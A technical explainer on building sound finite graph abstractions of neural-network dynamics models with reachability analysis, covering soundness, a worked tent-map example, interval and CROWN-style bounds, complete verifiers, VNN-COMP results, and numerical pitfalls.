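# Sound finite abstractions of neural dynamics models built with reachability analysis

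## What is a finite abstraction of a neural dynamics model, and when is it sound?

A neural dynamics model is a trained neural network f that predicts the next state of a system from its current state. The state is a list of numbers, for example a vehicle's position, heading and speed. Time advances in discrete steps, and the network computes x(k+1) = f(x(k)), or x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) if the system also receives an input u such as a steering command. Feeding each prediction back into the network produces a trajectory x(0), x(1), x(2), …. Engineers use such models when the physics is too complicated to write down or when part of the system is a black box. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) cites uses in robotics, biology and reinforcement learning, where a controller can train against the learned model. If the controller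 is also a neural network, it can be connected to the model so that the closed loop is a single network that maps each state to the next.

A finite abstraction of f is a graph with finitely many nodes, each representing a region of the state space. An edge from one region to another means that the network may map some state in the first to a state in the second in one step. The abstraction is sound if it includes every transition the network can make, though it may well also include transitions the network can't make.

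### Why a finite graph

The interesting properties of a dynamics model concern whole trajectories. A safety property requires that a trajectory never enter an unsafe region U. A reach-avoid property requires that it reach a goal region G at some step and, at every earlier step, stay inside the domain and outside U. Such requirements are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators to ordinary logic: ○p (p holds at the next step), □p (p holds at every step from now on), ◇p (p holds at some step) and p 𝒰 q (p holds until q does, and q eventually does). Safety is □¬U, and reach-avoid is ¬U 𝒰 G if U includes everything outside the domain. Operators can be nested to express more complex requirements, such as □◇G, which requires a trajectory to visit G infinitely often.

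Simulation cannot settle any of these, because it covers only the chosen starting states, for a finite number of steps. Reachability analysis propagates a whole set of states through the network at each step, so it covers every starting state in the set, but an ordinary run still stops at a finite horizon. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey of the field, describes reachability analysis as a way to check a more restricted set of behaviours where exhaustive checking is infeasible.

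A finite graph can be checked exhaustively, even over unbounded time, because an infinite path through finitely many nodes must revisit some of them. A model checker (a program that decides temporal properties on such graphs) can therefore refute "the path eventually reaches G" by finding a reachable cycle that avoids G, and confirm it by showing that no such cycle is reachable. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) notes that model checking mostly handles finite or countable state spaces, with special exceptions such as timed automata. The domain of a neural network is a continuum, so a finite abstraction is needed before model checking can be applied. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should build this kind of symbolic abstraction while they learn their predictive model, so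 that one is always available for verification.

### Cells, images and edges

A partition divides a bounded domain X, normally the region that the training data cover, into finitely many non-overlapping cells that together fill X. The simplest partition is a grid of boxes. Adams and colleagues also require the partition to respect the regions of interest, which means that each goal or obstacle is exactly a union of cells, so all states in a cell agree on which regions they are in. When a round obstacle makes this impossible, the labels must be conservative, so a cell counts as goal only if it lies wholly inside the goal, and as obstacle if it touches the obstacle at all. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) extends that rule to whole LTL formulas.

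The image f(q) of a cell q is the set of all next states that f reaches from q. If the model has inputs, the image is the set reached from q under any allowed input. Computing an image exactly is in general intractable for a network, so in practice one uses a neural network verifier to compute an enclosure, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the image. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one of the leading tools, shows how to obtain guaranteed bounds on every coordinate of the next state for all states in a box. The transition graph has an edge from q to each cell that the enclosure of f(q) intersects. An edge is spurious if f(q) itself does not intersect the target cell. A path is a sequence of cells in which each cell has an edge to the next.

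The network may also predict a state outside X, so the graph needs one more node, "outside", for the rest of the space. Adams and colleagues make this node absorbing, meaning that its only edge leads back to itself. This loses little, since there is no reason to trust a network's predictions away from its training data. For the same reason, Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024) confine their networks to a "working zone" in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*.

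### The soundness condition

Write Post(q) for the set of successors of q in the graph. The abstraction is sound if, for every cell q,

f(q) ⊆ the union of all cells q′ in Post(q),

where "outside" counts among the possible successors. Peper and colleagues state the same condition, together with the demand that the cells cover the whole domain and every initial state. A graph built from enclosures meets it automatically, because the image lies in the enclosure and the enclosure lies in the union of the cells it meets.

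The condition concerns one step at a time, but it is enough for trajectories of any length. Let x(0), x(1), … be a trajectory, and let q(k) be the cell that contains x(k). Since x(k) lies in q(k), the next state x(k+1) = f(x(k)) lies in the image of q(k), and by the condition some successor of q(k) contains it. Cells do not overlap, so this successor can only be q(k+1). There is therefore an edge from q(k) to q(k+1) for every k, and q(0), q(1), … is a path. If the trajectory leaves X, the path moves to "outside" at that step and stays there, whatever the trajectory does afterwards. (So the path follows the trajectory only up to its first exit, and a property to be checked on the graph should treat an exit as a failure.)

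Computer scientists call the link between the network and the graph a simulation relation. A state x is related to a cell q when x lies in q, and whenever the network moves x to x′, the graph has a transition from q to some cell q′ that contains x′. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) proves soundness in this form, with two further conditions, that a goal cell contains only goal states and that every unsafe state lies in an unsafe cell.

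The proof doesn't require the graph to be useful. A graph with an edge from every node to every node is sound for any network, but useless. The effort goes into keeping the number of surplus edges small.

### An example small enough to solve by hand

The tent network is f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) on the domain [0, 1], where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For x ≤ 1/2, the second ReLU outputs 0, so f(x) = 2x. For x > 1/2, both ReLUs have positive output, so f(x) = 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x. The graph is shaped like a tent, rising from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falling back to 0 at x = 1. We split the domain into three cells, A = [0, 1/3), B = [1/3, 2/3) and C = [2/3, 1], where a round bracket means the endpoint is excluded.

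The network doubles x on A, so the image of A is [0, 2/3), the union of A and B. The tent peaks at the middle of B, so the network maps both halves of B into [2/3, 1], and the image of B is exactly C. On C the network decreases from f(2/3) = 2/3 to f(1) = 0, so the image of C is [0, 2/3], which contains A and B and meets C only at 2/3. A state x in C stays in C only if 2 − 2x ≥ 2/3, which holds only at the fixed point x = 2/3. No state leaves [0, 1], so no cell has a transition to "outside".

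| Cell | Image | Successors | Successors if all boxes are closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = [0, 1/3) | [0, 2/3) | A, B | A, B, C |
| B = [1/3, 2/3) | [2/3, 1] | C | B, C |
| C = [2/3, 1] | [0, 2/3] | A, B, C | A, B, C |

The table includes the last column because verifiers work with closed boxes. If A and B include their upper endpoints, the image of A touches C at 2/3 and the image of B touches B at 2/3, which adds an edge from A to C and a self-loop on B. On the exact graph, no path spends two consecutive steps in B, but the self-loop breaks this property. Some convention for boundaries is therefore necessary, and Peper and colleagues use half-open cells that contain their lower faces but not their upper ones. Here that removes the self-loop on B, since 2/3 is no longer in B. It does not by itself remove the edge from A to C, because a verifier that reports the closed interval [0, 2/3] as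 its enclosure for A still includes 2/3, even though that value is never attained.

The opposite error, a missing edge, is worse, and it happens easily when one builds the graph from simulated transitions. For example, only one state in C, 2/3, takes the self-loop on C. A random sample will practically never include this state, and a computer cannot store it exactly in binary because 2/3 has no finite binary expansion. One would then wrongly conclude from the graph that every state in C leaves C at the next step. Longer simulations are also misleading, because a number stored in binary is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, and each application of f halves the denominator. Every simulated run of the tent network therefore ends at 0, whereas the trajectories from most real starting points never reach 0.

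Peper and colleagues include sampling among their methods and are clear that it can miss real transitions. Instead of a guarantee of soundness, they offer a statistical certificate. In their worked example, 10,000 samples establish with 95% confidence that the graph contains every transition that a uniformly drawn state takes with probability at least 10%. But the example has 1,000 cells of equal size, so no transition out of a single cell can have a probability above 0.1%, and the guarantee doesn't cover any particular edge. The certificate only bounds the the total probability of the unseen transitions below 10%, with the same confidence, which may be useful but doesn't make the abstraction sound.

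### What carries over to the network, and what does not

If a model checker finds that every path from a cell q satisfies some property, then every trajectory that starts in q satisfies it too. This holds because some path follows each trajectory, cell by cell, through the same goals and obstacles, so if a trajectory violated the property, that path would violate it as well. Reed and colleagues prove their transfer theorems by contrapositive in this way, first for reach-avoid and then for LTL.

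A path in the abstraction need not match any trajectory of the network, and a property that fails on the abstraction may still hold for the network. The path C, C, A in the tent graph shows both. The graph allows it because C has edges to C and to A, but no trajectory follows it, because the only state that spends two consecutive steps in C is 2/3, which never leaves. So "some trajectory spends two steps in C and then moves to A" is true on the graph but false of the network. The property "a trajectory that spends two consecutive steps in C stays there forever" is true of the network, but the model checker will reject it and give C, C, A as a counterexample. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) explains this by distinguishing sound from complete abstractions. A complete abstraction gives a guarantee that is both sufficient and necessary,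 while one that is only sound gives a sufficient guarantee, so failure on it is inconclusive.

Published results sometimes claim more than the abstraction supports. Yang and colleagues trained small networks on human handwriting strokes, abstracted them into graphs of 28 and 27 cells, and reported three properties as true. Two of these require only that a suitable path exists in the graph, which proves nothing about the network because the graph may contain transitions the network cannot make. The third is that all paths from a certain cell go to one particular cell at the next step, and this carries over to the network if the graph is sound. However, Yang and colleagues also deleted self-loops based on sample counts, without proving that the network could not take them. If even one self-loop deleted at the starting cell was genuine, the third result is wrong.

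Inconclusive failures are common. Reed and colleagues used data to build an abstraction of a three-dimensional system that settles to the origin. The abstraction could not be used to prove that trajectories reach the goal, because uncertainty about the slow-moving dimensions left some cells with self-loops, which a path can follow forever. A second abstraction, built from the known equations, was enough to prove that trajectories reach the goal from every starting point in the space.

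Researchers therefore usually sort cells into three classes: "yes" if all paths from the cell satisfy the property, "no" if none do, and undecided otherwise. A "no" verdict also transfers to the model, because it is a claim about all paths, as long as the goals and obstacles are exact. Reed and colleagues enlarge their obstacles to be safe, so some trajectories that appear to cross one are harmless. For a simulated robot that steers by laser range readings, a system with 26 dimensions, they could place about 48% of the abstracted space in the "yes" class. Surplus edges do not explain all of the rest. They show one cell near an obstacle from which one trajectory is safe and another is not, so neither "yes" nor "no" would be right for that cell.

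### The network is not the system

All of this relates the graph to f. To draw conclusions about the physical system on which f was trained, we also need a bound ε on the distance between the predicted and true next states, and we have to widen every enclosure by ε. Reed and colleagues do the equivalent by enlarging the target cells by the error bound of their learned model, a Gaussian process (a statistical regression method that provides error estimates). Their guarantee holds with a stated confidence, not with certainty. Yang and colleagues give a condition for when the enclosure fits inside a single cell with a margin of ε.

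For the tent network, widening by any positive ε, however small, makes the images of all three cells extend beyond [0, 1], the image of A reach C, and the image of B overlap B itself. This increases the number of edges from six to eleven, and one can no longer prove even that the system stays in its domain. Finding a trustworthy ε is another problem. Samari and colleagues describe the mismatch between a learned model and the true dynamics as difficult to quantify.

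### From programs to networks

The methods used to build these abstractions are older than neural dynamics models. Amir Pnueli's work on reactive software brought temporal specifications into computer science in the 1970s, and model checking developed around them as a way to verify hardware and programs. Control theorists then extended the method to systems with continuous states, under the name of symbolic models or symbolic control. They had to bound the image of a cell under a differential equation or a nonlinear map, which was difficult. SCOTS, a tool that Peper and colleagues describe, computes where the centre of each cell goes and encloses that point in a box whose size comes from a bound on how fast nearby trajectories can separate.

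Neural networks have two roles in this tradition. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025), as in earlier work on neural abstractions, the network is a simplified model of a nonlinear system. In other work, the network is the system being simplified. When Adams and colleagues studied this second case in 2022, existing methods for neural dynamics models handled only simple safety properties and often ignored noise. They replaced the network with a finite model, put probability intervals on its edges to account for noise, and bounded each cell's image using techniques developed for neural network verification.

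## How are the possible next cells computed?

A verifier can find the edges of the graph in two ways. It can compute one enclosure of the next states for each cell q, and the graph gets an edge from q to every cell that the enclosure intersects. Or it can check, for each pair of cells (q, q′), whether any state in q has its next state in q′. The first method needs far fewer verifier calls, but the second can remove spurious edges that the first leaves in.

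### One enclosure per cell or one query per pair

Yang and colleagues compute one enclosure per cell and compare it with every cell of the partition, so N cells require N calls to a verifier and N² comparisons. Each comparison takes little computation, since it only checks whether two sets overlap. The comparisons are unnecessary on a regular grid with box enclosures, because dividing the ends of the enclosure by the cell width η gives the range of cells it covers in each coordinate. If the model has an input u, the verifier receives the box of all pairs (x, u) with x in q and u in the allowed range.

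Using one query for each pair of source and target cells, with "outside" as an extra target, requires N(N + 1) queries for N cells. For 1,000 cells, that is about a million queries instead of 1,000 enclosures, one per cell.

The extra calls improve precision, because even the tightest box ignores relations between coordinates. Suppose the image of a cell in a two-dimensional system is a thin diagonal line across a block of 10 × 10 cells. The line passes through at most 19 of them, but the smallest box around it covers all 100. A query about a cell in an off-diagonal corner of the block would show that the line misses it.

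Verifiers already accept queries of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that verifiers in this annual competition search for a counterexample. The specification describes an input region and a set of forbidden outputs. If we use q as the input region and q′ as the forbidden set, "unsat" means that there is no edge from q to q′, and "sat" comes with a state in q whose next state is in q′. For the target "outside", the forbidden set is a disjunction, because a state is outside if any one coordinate is too low or too high.

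Propagating intervals through a network takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice, and computing linear bounds takes somewhat more. An exact answer can take time exponential in the number of neurons, and Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding such queries for ReLU networks is NP-complete.

### Interval propagation

Passing a box through the network one layer at a time gives an enclosure with the least computation. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) gives the condition for this to be safe: for every set that enters a layer, the computed output set must contain everything the layer can produce from it. If each layer meets the condition, the final set contains the image of the box.

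For an affine layer Wx + b whose input lies between l and u, let W⁺ be the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. The output then lies between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the tent network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2), when x is in cell B, the input to the first ReLU lies in [1/3, 2/3] and the input to the second lies in [−1/6, 1/6]. Their outputs lie in [1/3, 2/3] and [0, 1/6], respectively. The lower end of the enclosure is therefore 2·(1/3) − 4·(1/6) = 0, and the upper end is 2·(2/3) − 4·0 = 4/3. The exact image of B is [2/3, 1].

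The method loses precision because it treats the two ReLUs as independent. The upper end 4/3 would require x = 2/3 in the first ReLU and x ≤ 1/2 in the second. The same problem occurs on cell C, although neither ReLU switches there. The network equals 2 − 2x on C, so its image is [0, 2/3], but interval arithmetic gives [−2/3, 4/3].

### Linear bounds: CROWN

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, keeps track of how each quantity depends on the network's input. It bounds the network from below and above by linear functions of x that are valid on the whole cell. To do this it replaces every ReLU by straight lines. For a neuron whose input z lies between l and u, there are three cases:

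- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on, and ReLU(z) = z.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off, and ReLU(z) = 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for any slope α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. CROWN's usual rule sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 if it is smaller, which keeps the area between the lines small.

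In a deep network, CROWN starts from an output coordinate and works backward. To find an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU by its upper line where the ReLU has a positive coefficient and by its lower line where the coefficient is negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the step until the bound depends only on the input. It needs the bounds l and u on the hidden neurons beforehand. These can come from interval propagation or from applying CROWN to the earlier layers, which is more precise but takes more computation.

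Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, prove that the sign rule interval propagation uses for affine layers can also turn the resulting linear functions into a box. They also point out that interval propagation is the special case in which all the bounding lines are horizontal.

On cell B, the first ReLU of the tent network is always on, so f(x) = 2x − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2). The second is unstable, with l = −1/6 and u = 1/6, and its upper line is (x − 1/2)/2 + 1/12. The ReLU has a negative coefficient, so its upper line provides the lower bound on f:

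f(x) ≥ 2x − 4·((x − 1/2)/2 + 1/12) = 2/3.

This is exact. The lower line α(x − 1/2) provides the upper bound:

f(x) ≤ 2x − 4α(x − 1/2) = (2 − 4α)x + 2α.

With α = 0, the upper bound is 2x, which reaches 4/3 at x = 2/3. With α = 1, it is 2 − 2x, which reaches 4/3 at x = 1/3. Both choices give the enclosure [2/3, 4/3], and CROWN's rule does not determine which to use because u = −l. With α = 1/2, the x terms cancel and the bound is exactly 1.

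### Optimised slopes: α-CROWN

α-CROWN searches for the slopes α that give the tightest bound instead of fixing them in advance. In the example, the upper end of the enclosure is 4/3 − 2α/3 for α up to 1/2 and 2/3 + 2α/3 for larger α. Gradient descent on this V-shaped function leads to α = 1/2 from either side. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without losing soundness. In larger networks, each unstable neuron has its own slope, and the best slopes may differ from one output bound to another.

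The methods yield these graphs for the tent network:

| Method | Enclosure of f(B) | Edges from A | Edges from B | Edges from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4/3] | A, B, C | A, B, C, outside | A, B, C, outside |
| CROWN, slope 0 or 1 | [2/3, 4/3] | A, B, C | C, outside | A, B, C |
| α-CROWN, slope 1/2 | [2/3, 1] | A, B, C | C | A, B, C |

The first two graphs have an edge from B to "outside", so a model checker cannot confirm that the state stays in [0, 1]. The third has no edge to "outside" from any cell, which proves that every trajectory from [0, 1] stays there forever. All three graphs have the spurious edge from A to C, because the boxes are closed.

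Optimising the slopes does not always give the exact image. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) in two separate neurons and subtracts one from the other always outputs 0. On the cell [−1, 1], the upper line for the first neuron is (x + 1)/2 and the lower line for the second is αx, so the upper bound on the difference is (1/2 − α)x + 1/2. The best choice, α = 1/2, gives a bound of 1/2, and by symmetry the enclosure is [−1/2, 1/2]. Because the lines bound each neuron separately, no choice of slopes can capture the fact that the two neurons' outputs are always equal. Smaller cells reduce this error because fewer neurons are unstable on them and the lines fit more closely.

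Other activation functions need their own bounding lines and a proof that the lines are valid. Gu and colleagues had language models propose rules for computing these lines, and accepted a rule only after an automatic prover showed it was sound for all possible bounds on the neuron's input. One of their targets was HardSigmoid, a piecewise linear version of the sigmoid. They knew of no generally sound rule for it in DeepPoly, a close relative of CROWN.

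### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own unknown between −1 and 1. Affine layers map zonotopes to zonotopes exactly. For an unstable ReLU, a common rule uses two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l) and adds a new unknown for the position between them. On cell B we can write x = 1/2 + e₁/6. Since λ = 1/2, the second ReLU becomes e₁/12 + 1/24 + e₂/24, and the output is

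2x − 4·(e₁/12 + 1/24 + e₂/24) = 5/6 − e₂/6.

The unknown e₁ cancels, so the enclosure is [2/3, 1], which is again exact. This is partly luck, because the rule gives the best slope for this cell but is not guaranteed to do so in general.

A star set has the same form as a zonotope, but its unknowns can be subject to any linear inequalities, not just bounds of −1 and 1. Approximate star methods give each unstable ReLU output y a new unknown with the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Both lower bounds apply at once, so there is no slope to choose. But finding the range of an output requires solving linear programs.

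The exact version of the method splits the set in two wherever a neuron is unstable, one part with the neuron on and one with it off. After k splits there may be 2ᵏ parts, although many are usually empty. B splits into two parts, [1/3, 1/2] and [1/2, 2/3], and each maps onto [2/3, 1].

One can compare zonotopes and star sets with the grid without first converting them to boxes. A linear program can decide whether a star set intersects a cell, which removes many of the corner cells in the diagonal example without a separate verifier call for each.

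### Complete verifiers

A complete verifier decides a query exactly if it has enough time. One approach is mixed-integer programming, in which an off-the-shelf solver handles linear constraints together with variables that may only be 0 or 1. Each unstable neuron gets one such variable, a, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The constraints force y = z if a = 1 and y = 0 if a = 0. Stable neurons don't need the variable a, so tight bounds from a method that needs less computation make the program smaller. α,β-CROWN, the most successful of the competition verifiers, therefore runs α-CROWN first when it uses this approach.

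Its main method is branch and bound. The verifier first computes bounds that are quick to compute. If they don't decide the query, it splits the problem into parts, bounds each part, and repeats until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. It can split the input box, which works well in low dimensions, or split on an unstable neuron. Splitting between the two copies of ReLU(x) isn't possible, but cutting [−1, 1] at 0 settles that example, since the output is x − x for x ≥ 0 and 0 − 0 for x ≤ 0.

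After a split on a neuron, the bounds have to take the new condition into account, and this is the purpose of β. Take cell B and the query whether f(x) can exceed 1. On the part where the second neuron is off, f(x) = 2x, but CROWN still works with the whole box [1/3, 2/3] and reports 4/3 as the upper bound. On this part x ≤ 1/2, so adding β(1/2 − x) with any β ≥ 0 can only raise the bound, which keeps it valid:

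f(x) ≤ 2x + β(1/2 − x).

With β = 2, the right-hand side is 1. The part where the neuron is on works the same way, so a single split is enough to prove that no state in B leaves the domain. The verifier optimises both α and β by gradient steps, so the whole computation can run on a graphics processor without a linear programming solver.

Later additions reduce the number of parts. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the α,β-CROWN team's description of a technique that removes regions of the input box where the bounds already rule out a counterexample. The team reports that it reduced problem size and total running time by more than half when they verified certain stability certificates.

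### Cheap bounds first, exact queries for the doubtful edges

In practice the two routes combine well:

1. Compute an enclosure of every cell's image with CROWN or α-CROWN, many cells at a time, and list the cells it meets.
2. Evaluate the network at some states of each cell. If a next state lands clearly inside a listed cell, the edge is genuine and needs no further work.
3. Send the remaining edges to a complete verifier, and delete an edge only if the verifier proves that no state takes it.

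The graph is sound after the first step, and the later steps can only make it more precise, so the computation can stop when time runs out. It makes sense to start with the edges to "outside" and to obstacles, because a single one of these can prevent a safety proof.

The tent network has 12 possible pairs of a cell and a target. CROWN with slope 0 leaves eight edges. Simulating a few states confirms five of them: A to A, A to B, B to C, C to A and C to B. This leaves three queries for the verifier. It deletes the edge from B to "outside". For the self-loop on C, it finds the state 2/3, so this edge is genuine.

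The edge from A to C is harder to remove. A verifier that works on closed boxes returns x = 1/3, which does map to 2/3. This point is in the closed box for A, but the half-open convention assigns it to B, so it doesn't justify the edge. One can remove the edge only by hand or with a verifier that handles strict inequalities.

Some verifiers follow a similar order within a single query. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, first runs simulations to look for a counterexample, then tries two approximate analyses of increasing precision, and finally uses its exact star-set analysis.

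### How well current verifiers perform

VNN-COMP is the best public evidence of what complete verifiers can do. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost and award 10 points for a correct answer, none for a timeout and −150 for a wrong answer. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025, and solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or about 94%. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built over two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came a close second with 3,108. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed, well behind.

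Ladner and colleagues also include a simple baseline, SuperSimple. It looks for counterexamples and otherwise relies on CROWN and α-CROWN, without any splitting. Comparing it with α,β-CROWN shows how much the exact part of a verifier contributes:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Proofs by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 | 186 | 186 | 139 | 54 |
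| Cersyve (safety certificates for control) | 2–6 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| CORA (image classification, short timeouts) | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 152 | 25 | 21 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 127 | 0 |

The queries in the first two rows are the closest to those an abstraction needs. The results suggest that for networks with a handful of inputs and a few hundred neurons, a complete verifier can usually settle a query within a couple of minutes, and that bounds without splitting often can't. But the input regions in these benchmarks can be much larger than a cell. Each Cersyve query, for example, covers the entire state space. On a fine grid, bounds without splitting should do considerably better than 54 out of 139.

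The zero for CIFAR-100 is weak evidence about α-CROWN's performance, because the proposers removed all instances that plain CROWN could prove. Building an abstraction requires a very large number of mostly easy queries, so a tool's speed on easy queries matters most. VNN-COMP hardly measures this speed, because it allows an average of 141 seconds per regular-track instance and has awarded no bonus for speed in the last two years.

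Start-up time is one example. The organisers measured times from 0.9 seconds for the star-set tool nnenum to 10.9 seconds for the ACT framework, with 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN. They allow for this overhead when setting timeouts, so it doesn't hurt a tool's score. But someone who launched α,β-CROWN separately for each of the million pairs in a 1,000-cell partition would wait about 65 days for start-up alone. Loading the network once and passing it many cells in a batch avoids this. Ladner and colleagues list a batch mode among their ideas for future competitions.

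One benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, contains a neural dynamics model. It combines a controller and a stability certificate with a small ReLU network that approximates the motion of a quadrotor in a plane. The whole network has six inputs and 275 parameters. The queries check whether the certificate holds in ring-shaped regions of the state space, so they also concern a single step. Sasaki (2026) describes a related competition, a category of ARCH-COMP, that covers how a neural network and the system it controls behave together over time. VNN-COMP is a closer match for computing edges, because an edge depends on one application of f.

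### How a genuine edge can go missing

All the methods above are sound in theory, but an implementation can still miss an edge. The crudest way to miss one is to propagate only the corners of a cell. This is exact for affine maps, which send a box to the convex hull of its corners' images, so it also works inside an activation region, where the network is affine. It fails on cell B, whose endpoints both map to 2/3. The method concludes that 2/3 is the only possible next state, although x = 1/2 maps to 1. The graph still has an edge from B to C, but only because 2/3 happens to lie in C. If we divided C at 5/6, the graph would have no edge from B to the upper half of C, which states near 1/2 do reach. The method also takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, since a box in 26 dimensions has about 67 million corners.

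A more common mistake is to mishandle timeouts. An undecided query scores zero in the competition, but in an abstraction it has to count as an edge, whether the verifier timed out, crashed or ran out of memory. A program that adds edges only when the verifier answers "sat" will silently drop these edges, so it is safer to start with every candidate edge and delete only those with an "unsat" answer.

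The bounds above assume exact arithmetic, but most tools compute with 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers, so rounding can put a computed upper bound slightly below the true one. The standard remedy is to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every operation. PyRAT is claimed to be sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, though not on graphics processors.

On the tent network, outward rounding destroys the proof that the state stays in [0, 1], just as widening by ε does. A slightly larger domain restores it. Take [−3m, 1 + m] for some small m, such as 0.001. The network maps negative states to 0 and maps 1 + m to −2m, so all next states lie in [−2m, 1], at a distance of at least m from the edge of the domain. (The slope matters here as well. On the enlarged cell A, the first neuron is slightly unstable, and CROWN's usual rule would choose slope 1 and report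 a lower bound of −6m, outside the domain. Slope 0 gives the correct bound, 0.)

Rounding can also cause errors at cell boundaries. A computer cannot store 1/3 exactly, so A and B should use the same stored number for their shared boundary, or there may be a gap between them. When converting an enclosure into a range of grid cells, the program should treat an endpoint very close to a boundary as belonging to both neighbouring cells.

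Optimisation solvers add their own tolerances. Gurobi, which several verifiers use, by default accepts solutions that violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, and numerical error can also make it wrongly report that no solution exists. To guard against these errors, one can enlarge the target cell by a margin well above the tolerance before trying to prove that no state reaches it, though this may add a few spurious edges.

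VNN-COMP faced the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification by a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses it by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives its points, but the organisers don't treat the counterexample as evidence against a tool that answered "unsat". In an abstraction, such a near miss should count as an edge. Ladner and colleagues add that even their reference run uses rounded arithmetic and may differ from the real-valued function that verifiers analyse. If the graph is to cover the network as it runs on a computer, the margin must also include this difference.

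Finally, verifiers contain bugs. The 2026 report lists 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN and 955 for the newcomer Agate, whose developer attributes them partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. These totals don't separate false "sat" answers, which only leave spurious edges in the graph, from the more serious false "unsat" answers, which remove real edges. Some tools don't claim that their "unsat" answers are proofs. SobolBox, for example, derives them from sampled outputs, so they can't justify deleting an edge, even though none of its 115 "unsat" answers on ACAS Xu was penalized.

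To test for false "unsat" answers, the α,β-CROWN team designed a benchmark with counterexamples that are hard to find. Kaulen and colleagues note that every instance in the 2025 version had one, so any "unsat" answer pointed to a bug. Someone building an abstraction can run a similar check that takes little compute by simulating many transitions and confirming that each one appears in the graph. A missing edge exposes an error, but finding none doesn't prove that the graph is sound. A stronger safeguard would be for verifiers to accompany every "unsat" answer with a proof that a small independent program could check. The competition's organisers name this as a long-term goal.

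## How does the size of the cells affect precision?

A cell can have many successors because the verifier's enclosure is loose, or because the cell is so wide that even its exact image covers many cells. Smaller cells reduce both errors but often leave the number of successors per cell unchanged.

### Counting the successors of a cell

An interval of width w, placed at random on a line divided into cells of width η, meets w/η + 1 cells on average. It meets one cell, plus one more for every cell boundary inside it, and because boundaries are η apart, it contains w/η of them on average.

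Now suppose the network stretches a cell by a factor L, so the image has width Lη, and the enclosure extends δ beyond the image on each side. The enclosure has width Lη + 2δ and meets L + 2δ/η + 1 cells on average. A box in n dimensions meets the product of the numbers for its coordinates. If L and δ are the same in every coordinate, the average number of successors is

(L + 2δ/η + 1)ⁿ.

Weber, Rungger and Reissig (2017), in *Optimized State Space Grids for Abstractions*, prove a general version in which each coordinate has its own cell width. They tested it on a double pendulum mounted on a cart, with four state variables, five possible inputs and about 194 million cells. The formula predicted 54.6 billion transitions, and the abstraction had 55.7 billion, or about 57 successors for each cell and input. When they changed the proportions of the cells but kept their volume, the number of transitions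 fell to 30.3 billion, and a control task that had no solution on the first abstraction became solvable.

The formula assumes random placement, which can fail on special grids. For example, the tent network doubles distances and maps the cell boundaries of an equal grid onto other cell boundaries. The exact image of a cell away from the peak therefore fills two cells and at most touches a third, while the formula gives an average of three.

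### Smaller cells, same number of edges

With L = 1 and no gap, the formula gives 2ⁿ successors, which is 4 in two dimensions, 8 in three and 1,024 in ten. This number does not depend on the cell width η, because the image shrinks at the same rate as the cells it covers.

*An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example that shows this without a verifier. The system is f(x) = x² on [0, 1], divided into five equal cells. Its exact graph has nine edges, or 1.8 per cell. Since f increases from 0 to 1, the images of the cells lie end to end and together cross each of the four inner boundaries once, which gives 5 + 4 edges. With N cells there are at most 2N − 1 edges, so the average stays below two per cell however fine the grid is.

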